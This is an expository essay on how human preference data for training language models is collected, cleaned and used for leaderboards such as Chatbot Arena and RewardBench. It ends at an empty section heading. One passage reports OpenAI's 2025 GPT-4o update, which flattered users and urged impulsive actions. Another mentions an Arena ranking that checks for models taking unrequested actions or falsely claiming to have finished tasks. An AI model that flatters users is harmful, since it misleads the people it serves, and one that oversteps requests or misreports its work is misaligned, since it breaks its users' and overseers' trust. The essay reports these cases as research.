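In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive. The deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese survey of the industry from 虎嗅网, gives the same figure. A vendor sees its customers' guidelines and unreleased answers, and Meta now owned part of the vendor its rivals used. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale.

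Mercor, founded in 2023, hires lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to judge models' answers, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier, according to a financial document obtained by the news site The Information. About 91% of this came from companies that build general-purpose models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). The same article names Surge AI as a specialist in RLHF and expert preference data. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor was in talks in July at a valuation of $20 billion, although a security breach had cost it Meta's business.

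According to 虎嗅网, demand from laboratories is also moving from labels to whole tasks, simulated environments where a model can practise them, and programs that check the result. Deeptune, which Mercor bought, builds such environments. The vendors' revenue therefore doesn't depend on the pair format, so vendors are unlikely to be the reason laboratories keep using it.

### Two numbers and a discard button

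A team without half a million dollars can run its own annotation with free software. Argilla's tutorial *Train a reward model for RLHF*, run in August 2023, provides code for every step from the annotator's screen to the trained reward model. Anyone who copies that code also adopts the tutorial's definition of preference.

The screen shows an instruction and two responses. Annotators may enter 1 or 2, and Argilla tells them to press "discard" if the responses are equally good or equally bad, so a tie between two excellent responses looks the same as a tie between two dangerous ones. A script then keeps only the submitted votes, counts them for each record and puts the winning response under "chosen". A vote of two to one produces the same row as a vote of three to none. If two annotators disagree, the vote that comes first in the stored list wins, because Python's counting tool breaks ties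 that way.

The output has two columns, "chosen" and "rejected". It omits the annotator's ID, although the software has a field for it. It also omits the prompt. Argilla describes the script as combining the instruction with the two responses, but the script returns only the responses. The resulting reward model is therefore trained on which responses people preferred, without the prompts they were responding to.

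The template also comes with ready-made guidelines, which Argilla adapted from InstructGPT. They include the rule that for most tasks "being truthful and harmless is more important than being helpful". But the template collects training data, and OpenAI had put helpfulness first for that kind of data.

Users with no annotators can load 7,401 records that already contain answers. A script, not a person, produced these answers by marking the human-written response as the winner every time and the response from a model called Falcon as the loser. The reward model in the tutorial then picked the "preferred" response in 93.7% of the test pairs, which shows that it could tell human writing from Falcon's.

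Argilla doesn't require any of this. It mentions that users can ask for rankings of more than two responses, and a user could add a third option by editing one line. Nobody seems to have counted how many teams did. Still, one would expect a format to become standard this way, with newcomers copying working code and learning from it that preference data has two columns.

### Who passes the test

Vendors and laboratories check annotators' work because some people click at random to finish sooner and others misread the guidelines. A common check is the golden question, a task whose answer the buyer already knows, mixed in with the others. Golden questions work well for tasks like "Is there a dog in this picture?" *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that preference data has no such answer key, because annotators can differ without anyone being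 wrong. Researchers often use their own choices as the answer key instead.

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 applicants on 20 pairs of answers and hires those who agree with its researchers on at least 15. In 12 of the pairs, one answer contains a plain error. In the other eight, both answers are correct, but one is blunt and the other cautious, and the researchers always prefer the cautious one. Seventy applicants share that preference, while the other 30 consistently prefer the blunt answer. All the applicants are careful and pick the answer they don't prefer only 10% of the time.

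| Applicant | Expected agreement with the researchers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, prefers cautious answers | 18 of 20 | 99% |
| Careful, prefers blunt answers | 11.6 of 20 | 1% |
| Careless (wrong 25% of the time), prefers cautious answers | 15 of 20 | 62% |

The laboratory will probably hire 69 people who like caution and nobody who likes bluntness. It would be far more likely to hire a careless person with the right taste (the last row) than a careful one with the wrong taste.

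Before the test, the applicants would have chosen the cautious answer 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). Afterwards, the annotators choose it 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this widens the gap between the two answers' scores from 0.66 points to 2.2. The quality statistics also improve, with the chance that two annotators agree on such a pair rising from 55% to 82%. Someone reading only the finished file would conclude that the guidelines were clear and that nearly everybody likes caution.

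The laboratory could avoid this by testing applicants only on the 12 pairs with a clear error. If it required nine correct answers, 97% of the careful applicants would pass, whichever style they preferred.

OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT resembled the first test. It used agreement of about 75% with the researchers as a soft cutoff, among other criteria. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a group from the same vendors without the screening test, and these annotators agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened ones did. Screening may therefore have excluded few people with minority views on ordinary requests. It is a greater worry on contested questions. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

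### What the client expects

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied this pressure by spending several weeks at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia and interviewing 24 people, including managers and engineers. Interviewees repeatedly defined "quality" as doing what the client expects. A reviewer in Buenos Aires said "I had been wrong all along" about an interpretation they had been sure of until the client rejected it.

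For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Julian Posada collected 210 sets of instructions and interviewed 55 people, mostly annotators in Venezuela and Argentina. One set of instructions includes the line "We value your individual opinion", followed by a warning that judges who give low-quality responses "will be banned and not paid". A Venezuelan worker named Gonzalo described a task on hateful posts in which the client wouldn't count "kick the latinos out" as hateful. As a Latino, Gonzalo read it as hateful, but he knew the client would mark that answer wrong. Workers on these platforms had no way to send comments to the client, so an objection like Gonzalo's would show up only as an error.

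Some forms had a third option with a misleading name. In a task with the labels "male", "female" and "other", annotators were told to pick "other" only if the picture contained no face. Like Argilla's discard button, this option marked failed tasks, so annotators had no way to label a face as anything but male or female.

The founder of the Sofia company defended standard labels. She said problems usually come from people understanding the same requirement differently, and seldom from laziness, and that a client can't train a product on five different definitions of a scratched car door. Many annotators also found clear instructions a relief. When one client let a team in Buenos Aires invent its own categories of vehicle, the team worried about what the client wanted. Miceli and colleagues accept that standardization is not harmful in itself, but they object to standards that serve only profit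 and to the lack of any record of who settled a disagreement and on what grounds.

Most of this fieldwork was done before the chatbot boom and concerned labels for images and short texts, so applying it to preference data is an inference. OpenAI's annotators, at least, could raise awkward cases with the researchers in a shared chat room. But the argument for consistency is weaker for preferences, because two people can prefer different answers without either being wrong, which isn't true of two different outlines of the same scratch.

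### Thirteen ways to clean a file

Filtering continues after the data is delivered. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) use their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, to compare 13 automatic methods for cleaning preference data. Some methods delete suspect records, and others swap the "chosen" and "rejected" answers in them.

| How the method checks a record | What it treats as unreliable | Versions |
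|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o scores both answers | The rejected answer scores higher | Delete; flip |
| Eight reward models trained on the same dataset score both answers | The chosen answer has the smallest lead, or trails | Delete; flip |
| Six public reward models vote | All six, or more than half, prefer the rejected answer | Delete or flip, under either rule |
| Software tags the prompt by topic | The prompt has few tags, or only tags already covered | Delete, under either rule |
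| A language model measures how far the prompt helps to predict an answer | It helps too little or too much, or the two answers differ least on this measure | Delete (two versions); flip |

None of these methods consults the annotator again or uses information about who the annotator was. The first three treat disagreement with a model as a sign of error. Yeh and Li define an unreliable label as one that favours the worse answer, which assumes that one answer in each pair is better for everybody.

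They cleaned four datasets with each method, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on each result, and used a separate reward model to score its answers. Deleting records raised the average score above that of the uncleaned data in 19 of 32 cases, while flipping their labels did so in only 3 of 20. The best method deleted any record on which more than half of the six reward models disagreed with the label. It had the highest average score on all four datasets, and on HH-RLHF it raised the score from 6.00 to 7.29.

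Flipping probably fails because many of the suspect labels weren't mistakes. Yeh and Li read 50 records that the voting method had flagged in one dataset and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings, vague questions and a request for product descriptions that supplied no products. Changing which of two useless answers is marked as preferred doesn't help. The method also seems to flag pairs in which both answers are harmful, since the models' votes on them tend to be mixed. A "both bad" button would have let the annotators report those pairs.

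These results show that cleaning can make a better training file, but not that the deleted judgments were wrong. Yeh and Li acknowledge that no true labels exist to check against, so they can't say how many good records each method threw away. The scoring also somewhat favours the winning method. That method deletes judgments that conflict with six reward models' scores, and a seventh reward model, quite possibly trained on similar data, is likely to score the result well. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's judgments with a person's on 50 examples from HH-RLHF and found good agreement, but a check that small would hardly reveal a minority whose choices the cleaning had removed.

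### What the guidelines leave open

Even detailed guidelines can't settle every case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares annotators to judges, who must also apply broad principles that sometimes conflict. If someone complains of tiredness, one answer may be more accurate, another more reassuring and a third quicker to recommend a doctor. An annotator who picks one has ranked those principles, but the record doesn't show the ranking.

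To recover it, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and asked GPT-4o which of two answers better followed each one, or whether neither did. They sorted each pair of answers into one of three groups.

- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- *Conflict*: principles favour different answers.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either answer.

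The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. The annotators' choices in those pairs show which principles they put first. Buyl and colleagues estimated a weight for each principle by treating the conflicts as contests between principles and applying the Bradley–Terry formula. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked near the top, and helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom.

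In HH-RLHF, the annotators went against the consensus of 21 principles 28.9% of the time, which Buyl and colleagues call arbitrary. That seems too harsh. The annotators didn't have these principles, which come from a later project, and Anthropic had told them to rely on their own idea of harm. GPT-4o decided which response each principle favoured, which Buyl and colleagues list as a limitation. When they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the annotators' place, it went against GPT-4o's consensus 9.3% of the time, so some of GPT-4o's verdicts are debatable. Claude could also decline to choose, and they left those pairs out of its total, whereas the human annotators had no neutral point on their scale. Some of the 28.9% is probably carelessness, and some comes from making people choose.

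Reward models learned the annotators' priorities fairly well. One trained on HH-RLHF ordered only 14% of the pairs of principles differently from the annotators. The language model trained with that reward model ordered 71% differently, about the same as before training. However, Buyl and colleagues measured the language model's priorities by asking it which of two answers was better, and a small model may be bad at that comparison without writing bad answers.

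### One file for three jobs

Whether an annotator's dissent counts as an error depends on why the annotator was asked. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks which they should follow and distinguishes three roles for annotators.

On the *extension* model, annotators stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case, and should choose as the designers would. On the *evidence* model, annotators give the designers evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or about what a community believes. On the *authority* model, annotators have a right to decide because they represent the public. Coyne thinks a lone freelancer has no such right. To have it, the annotators would have to be a random or representative group, and the laboratory would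 have to agree to be bound by their decisions.

Suppose a user asks for the lyrics of a rap chorus that contains a slur. Answer A quotes the chorus in full, and answer B leaves out the slur. The laboratory prefers B. Six of ten annotators choose B, and four choose A.

| Role | What the four who chose A did | What the laboratory should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Misjudged what the laboratory wants | Correct them, or replace them if it keeps happening |
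| Evidence about community views | Expressed a view that perhaps 40% of people hold | Keep their votes and record the split |
| Authority | Lost a vote | Accept the result and keep them for the next vote |

If the laboratory then stores the majority's choice as a pair, the row marks B as "chosen" and A as "rejected" in all three cases. Had the laboratory preferred A, it could have overruled the six annotators if their role was to extend its judgment, but it would have had to train on B if their role gave them authority.

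Coyne classifies InstructGPT as "extension", partly because of its screening test. Anthropic's early work fits better under "evidence", because the company let its annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and didn't dismiss people for disagreeing. Yet both companies' records use the same columns, so a researcher can merge them with a line of code.

The guidelines are often just as unclear. Coyne singles out OpenAI's instruction to ensure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whether annotators should apply company policy, their own judgment or the standards of their community. Annotators will differ in which they apply, and Coyne suggests this may partly explain why they so often disagree. Argilla's template contains a nearly identical sentence.

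Coyne recommends collecting judgments separately for different types of question and giving annotators a different role in each: extension for the chatbot's tone, evidence for medical facts and for what people find offensive, and authority for political controversies. This would cost more, and Coyne leaves open how to weigh the results against each other. Adding a dataset column that names the annotators' role would cost much less, but the standard DPO loss would not use it.

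## Public votes, user ratings and leaderboards, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, the best-known way to test whether training on pairs of answers has improved a model has been to show people two answers and ask which they prefer. Laboratories therefore now use the same kind of comparison to train models and to test them.

### How a vote becomes a score

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened Chatbot Arena, a free public website, in April 2023. It later became LMArena and has been called Arena since January 2026. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site works.

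1. A visitor types any prompt they like.
2. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, without names.
3. The visitor votes for one answer, or presses "tie" or "both are bad". Anyone who can't decide can keep chatting until one model pulls ahead.
4. The site reveals the models' names.
5. A program fits a Bradley–Terry score for each model to all the votes.

Unlike a reward model, which scores individual answers, Arena scores whole models. It publishes the scores on a scale borrowed from chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time and a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time.

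Chiang and colleagues asked Chatbot Arena's voters to compare answers rather than score them because nobody can hold a crowd of strangers to one grading standard. They counted about 90,000 voters by January 2024, compared with 143 people for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Arena's voters also ask their own questions, so they have some idea of what they want from the answer.

### What happens to "both are bad"

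Visitors often use the "tie" and "both are bad" buttons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined nearly 1.8 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024, of which 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". This is what one would expect if forced choices had been hiding judgments that favored neither response.

The ranking code that the Arena team published in 2023 counted "tie" and "both are bad" votes the same way, as half a win for each model. If 40 of 100 people choose model X, 24 choose model Y and 36 choose neither, X has 58 wins to Y's 42, a rating lead of 56 points. The lead is the same whether those 36 people found both answers superb or useless, so a model can top the leaderboard even if visitors reject much of what it writes.

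Chen and colleagues also looked at 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Within a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who first voted in 2024 started out harsher than those who first voted in 2023. But when people picked a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often in August 2024 as in January.

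Chen and colleagues think the rise happened because people had grown used to better AI. Harder questions could also explain part of it, and the public log doesn't include the prompts needed to rule that out. Controlling for language, topic and difficulty barely changed the trend, but those controls explain only about 2% of the variation in votes within a pair.

This is better evidence for comparisons than anything in the founding RLHF papers, which mostly assumed that people compare more consistently than they score. It is also a good argument for keeping the fourth button, which lets visitors reject both answers, because the scores show rapid progress that the rejection rate does not. A typical model on Arena in August 2024 had an expected score of about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, but visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end of that period (20.6%) as at the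 beginning (19.4%).

"Both are bad" votes can also distort the scores. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two-thirds of the votes that name a winner, and ties stay at 19% of all votes. If "both are bad" rises from 15.5% to 23.3%, the half-win rule shrinks the stronger model's lead from about 77 points to 68, even though its share of the votes that name a winner hasn't changed.

### Twenty-seven versions of one model

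A high place on the leaderboard brings press coverage and customers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited records covering two million Arena comparisons and 243 models. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. It found that Arena let companies test many unreleased versions of a model in private and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google tested ten, and no academic laboratory tested any.

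Companies benefit from private testing partly through luck. Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of a model, and each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way. The highest score will be about 20 points too high by chance. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

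Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That's true, but a company that can publish the luckier score benefits from ordinary noise. Arena's better point was that new votes after release wash the luck out. It put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and objected that Singh and colleagues had got much larger figures from a simulation whose spread they chose themselves. (Their text is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and 50 points for twenty in another.)

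But Arena's 11 points account only for luck. If the versions really differ, the company can release the one that visitors like most and keep its lead. Arena sees this as a service: "A good benchmark should help people find the best model," where "best" means best liked by Arena's visitors. The programmer Simon Willison thought Arena's first response missed the main problem, which was that companies could quietly drop every version except the winner and had a strong incentive to do so.

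Companies also learn what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7%. They also compared versions of a model trained on data mixtures with no Arena data and with 70% Arena data. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, was 23.5% without Arena data and 49.9% with it, a relative gain of 112%, but there was little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena's questions helps with similar questions, but not how far it would move a model up the public ranking.

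Arena denied favouring any developer. It said its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. In November 2025 Arena began showing, beside each rank, the best and worst places consistent with the margins of error.

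### Correcting for length and style

The Llama 4 version that Meta had placed near the top of the leaderboard was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and its answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that Meta used different models for different benchmarks.

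The Arena team had been working on the appeal of long answers since 2024. That August it added terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + γd)))

Here d measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and the program estimates γ, the effect of length, from the votes along with the scores. If γ is 0.25 and two models are equally good, the one whose answer is one unit longer wins 56% of the time. The corrected scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. Similar terms cover headings, bold type and lists, which had much less effect than length. The correction lowered GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini in the ranking and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Arena later made the corrected ranking its default.

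People sometimes prefer a longer answer because it contains more of what they need. Arena's correction removes the average effect of length whether voters were impressed by padding or valued a step that the shorter answer left out, because a vote doesn't record the reason for it. Arena therefore had to decide for its voters which reasons counted. Newer sites can collect reasons along with votes. *DSArena* (2026) describes one that does this when people compare complete data-analysis reports.

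### Testing reward models on pairs

In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released RewardBench, a public test for reward models. It has roughly 3,000 records in the pair format, covering chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model scores both answers to a prompt and gets the record right if it scores the chosen one higher.

Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, writes this measure as

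A = P[S(x, y⁺) > S(x, y⁻)]

where S is the model's score, x the prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. A model that gets 720 out of 1,000 independent records right has an estimated A of 72%, and the true figure probably lies between 67.7% and 76.3%. Li points out that the measure discards the strength of a preference, since winning by a hair counts as much as winning by a mile. It also depends entirely on who or what chose the winners. Agreement with a file of safety judgments is a different achievement from agreement with a file of mathematical ones.

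A method that predicts disagreement gains little on this measure. Suppose 100 people compare two answers about whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Sixty prefer the answer in favour, forty the one against, and each judgment becomes a record. The table compares three reward models by how many records they predict correctly and by the usual training penalty, averaged over the records.

| Predicted share preferring the answer in favour | Records right | Average penalty |
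|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60 of 100 | 1.85 |
| 60% | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| 50% ("it depends") | 0 of 100 | 0.69 |

A model that predicts a nearly unanimous vote gets the same mark as one that predicts the exact split. A model that gives both answers the same score gets no marks, because the chosen answer has to score higher. If the file kept only the majority's choice, the first two models would both get full marks.

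The penalty does separate them using the same hundred pairs, so the problem comes more from counting correct rankings than from the pair format. Neither measure gives credit for a written reason. Datasets with several judgments per answer make it possible to build methods that represent disagreement, but a method could do this well and still not move up a leaderboard that counts correct rankings.

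RewardBench 2, which the institute released in 2025, fixes part of this. Most of its questions have one good answer and three worse ones, so guessing gets 25% instead of 50%, and models score about 20 points lower than on the original. One section, called Ties, asks questions with several equally correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring "red" over "blue". This improves on a forced choice, but people already agree on which answers are correct. The section therefore tests whether a model recognises equally correct answers, which is easier than representing people who want different things.

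### The thumbs-up button

Companies also collect ratings from their users. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later began to withdraw it because the model had begun flattering users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

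The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also believed that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. It released the update on the strength of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

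OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings, so this remains the company's own diagnosis. It is still consistent with the gap between the preferences people state and the ones they hold. A person can enjoy being told that a bad plan is brilliant, press thumbs-up and regret the plan a month later. The thumbs were already single ratings, so switching from pairs to single ratings, which some trainers now accept, wouldn't have helped.

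### Did a shared test narrow the field?

The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson have made the broadest argument that tests like these narrow research. Their *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) draws on interviews and computational analysis to trace AI's research practices to the 1980s. Until then, researchers had explored freely and judged progress by peer review and theoretical agreement. The results disappointed funders, who cut their support. The US government then steered the field towards benchmarks, in which everyone works on the same task with the same data and the most accurate system wins. Koch and Peterson argue that this eventually concentrated the field on ever-larger deep learning models. Work on explaining models, preventing harm or saving energy suffered because it didn't raise benchmark scores.

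They also explain that benchmarks prevailed because a shared test made it clear what researchers should do, let newcomers contribute quickly and gave funders a result they could check. Singh and colleagues criticize Arena but cite the same history to support the view that leaderboards drove progress.

Preference research has benefited similarly. Before 2023, each laboratory reported how often its own annotators preferred its own model, and outsiders could hardly compare the figures. Arena's visitors vote without knowing whose model they are judging, and Chiang and colleagues found that these votes agreed well with expert raters' judgments. Anyone can install LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the leaderboards, and run it on the votes the company has released. A small team with a new method for training reward models can test it on RewardBench without hiring annotators.

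Koch and Peterson's argument applies only partly to preference data. Leaderboards can't explain why researchers adopted comparisons, because OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted them before Arena or RewardBench existed. They could help explain why researchers kept using comparisons, since leaderboards visibly reward methods that rank pairs better but not methods that explain disagreements. That inference is reasonable, but no study has counted the projects that researchers dropped or never started for this reason.

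*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critical studies and reports a widely shared view that benchmarks shape AI as well as measure it. But the review mostly leaves out tests judged by people, such as Arena. Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarks have become de facto standards that reward well-funded laboratories and close off other lines of research. Their argument about how these harms arise is philosophical, and they don't measure how much research has been lost.

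Most earlier benchmarks had fixed questions with known answers. Chiang and colleagues built Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, because those benchmarks missed much of what people use chatbots for. For a while, this voting made evaluation more varied.

More recently, pairwise preferences have also begun to influence fixed tests. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reweights the questions in standard tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge so that the tests rank models in the same order as a set of preferences does. The reweighted tests agreed with ArmoRM's helpfulness scores on the order of 78% of pairs of large models, up from 54%. The target preferences came from reward models, not from people using the systems, so a mathematics question gained weight if it helped to predict which models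 a reward model would score as more helpful.

By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes, and its paid evaluations, whose customers include the laboratories it ranks, were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), Arena now describes itself as having expanded from human preference to measuring factuality and how well models carry out tasks. It has also launched an alignment ranking, which IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) says checks whether a model takes actions nobody requested, attributes statements to the wrong source or falsely claims to have finished a task. A visitor comparing two answers could easily miss such faults, because a false report that the work is done reads like a true one.

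## Datasets that record more than a choice between two answers, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, several teams have released preference datasets that record more than a choice between two answers, or methods for using such data. These alternatives can fail to spread because they train worse models, because they cost more to collect, or because the standard training programs don't support them. Only the third reason would be an effect of shared tools. If those tools crowded out other kinds of preference data, we would expect to find richer datasets that trained models at least as well as pairs, at a similar cost, but that researchers ignored or simplified.

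### Ratings and degrees of preference

In 2024 the chipmaker Nvidia released HelpSteer2, a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues report in *HelpSteer2* that getting annotators to agree took a lot of work. They hired about 1,000 annotators through Scale AI, had at least three rate each answer, and added two more whenever the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. They and Scale AI then discarded about half of all the annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

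A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2's ratings and 73.9% after training on HH-RLHF, which has about 15 times as many records. The ratings may account for little of the difference, because HelpSteer2 also had newer answers and far more careful annotation.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) allows a fair test of ratings against preferences because people judged the same answers both ways. After rating both answers, annotators marked one as slightly better, better or much better and explained why. They could also say that neither answer was valid, but they couldn't declare a tie, because the team wanted them to look harder for differences.

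For each pair, the team kept the three most similar judgments. It dropped the pair if those three differed too much (10% of pairs) or averaged about zero (22%). Annotators could not enter a zero, so these rules removed every pair on which the three remaining annotators disagreed about which answer was better. All three therefore agreed on the better answer in each of the 7,118 pairs left for training.

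The team used the degrees by multiplying the usual penalty for a record by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much better the chosen answer was. If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher, the penalty is 0.31 for "slightly better" and 0.94 for "much better". Entering a "much better" pair in the file three times would have much the same effect. The pair format can therefore also carry this information, but the file would look as if more people had voted.

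| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Which answer won | 91.5 |
| Which answer won, and by how much | 92.7 |
| All five ratings | 92.4 |
| The helpfulness rating alone | 93.0 |
| The helpfulness rating, then graded preferences | 93.7 |

Scores on a test the size of RewardBench can vary by roughly a point by chance, so ratings and graded preferences performed about equally well, while data recording only the winner did slightly worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. Ratings and preferences also seem to complement each other, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

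The degrees made almost no difference when the team trained a chatbot directly on the pairs with DPO. The models scored 52.8 on ArenaHard without them and 52.9 with them. The training method mattered much more here than the format. A model trained by reinforcement learning with the team's best reward model scored 85.0, although its answers were about 45% longer.

Ratings were no worse in quality than choices between two answers. They cost more to collect carefully, and TRL, a popular library, has no dataset format for them. But Nvidia released its own training code along with the data, so the lack of support in TRL was more an inconvenience than a barrier for anyone who wanted to use ratings.

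Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, ask what happens when a file leaves out how large a preference was. Suppose a share p of people would prefer answer A, and the reward model gives A a probability σ of winning. Ideally the penalty would reflect both camps:

−p log σ − (1 − p) log(1 − σ)

A record that contains only "A won" treats p, the share of people who prefer A, as 1. The resulting error is proportional to 1 − p. Lin and colleagues use the square of this error, which is 16 times larger for a pair on which 60% agree than for one on which 90% agree. They therefore recommend training on pairs with large and similar differences.

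The researchers estimate how large the differences between answers are by training a reward model on all the pairs and taking the gap between its two scores. They consider it unaffordable to ask people instead, because where opinion is divided more evenly than 70 to 30, measuring the split to within ten points would take between 28 and 97 judgments per pair. To check the estimates, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original label 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, and less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest.

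Lin and colleagues report that keeping only the pairs with large gaps gave better results on three open models. However, one of their measures is the reward model's confidence, which would tend to rise anyway if the training data contained no close calls. Stiennon and colleagues found the reverse in 2020, when leaving out low-confidence judgments made their model worse. The filter also removes the questions on which people disagree most. It uses an estimate of how strongly people feel to delete rows, and the remaining file is still in the pair format.

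### One answer at a time

The simplest alternative to a pair is a single answer marked good or bad. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed how to train a model on such marks. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly.

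In DPO, the rejected answer serves as the reference point. KTO replaces it with z₀, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point across all its answers. Write r for the logarithm of how many times more likely the model now is to give a particular answer than it was at the start. The penalties are

good answer: λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

bad answer: λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)))

where λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad answers count. Take β = 0.1, z₀ = 0 and both weights at 1. If training makes a good answer 100 times as likely, r is 4.6 and the penalty falls from 0.50 to 0.39. If it makes a bad answer 100 times as likely, the penalty rises to 0.61. An annotator who thinks both answers are useless can mark both as bad, and the training program will use both marks.

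Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and that it could match DPO with up to 90% fewer good answers. But in the main comparison they split existing pairs, marking each chosen answer as good and each rejected one as bad, so nobody had judged the answers one at a time. The result shows that the method doesn't need pairs, which is useful to a company with many thumbs-up ratings, but it gives little evidence about whether people's single verdicts are as informative as their comparisons.

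Other researchers have adopted KTO. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it for diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in stages instead of writing it word by word. *SLIME* (2026), a paper about a different training method, repeats the claim that KTO equals or exceeds DPO. A direct comparison from 2025, described below, was less favorable to KTO. TRL supports KTO with an experimental trainer.

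### Rankings kept whole

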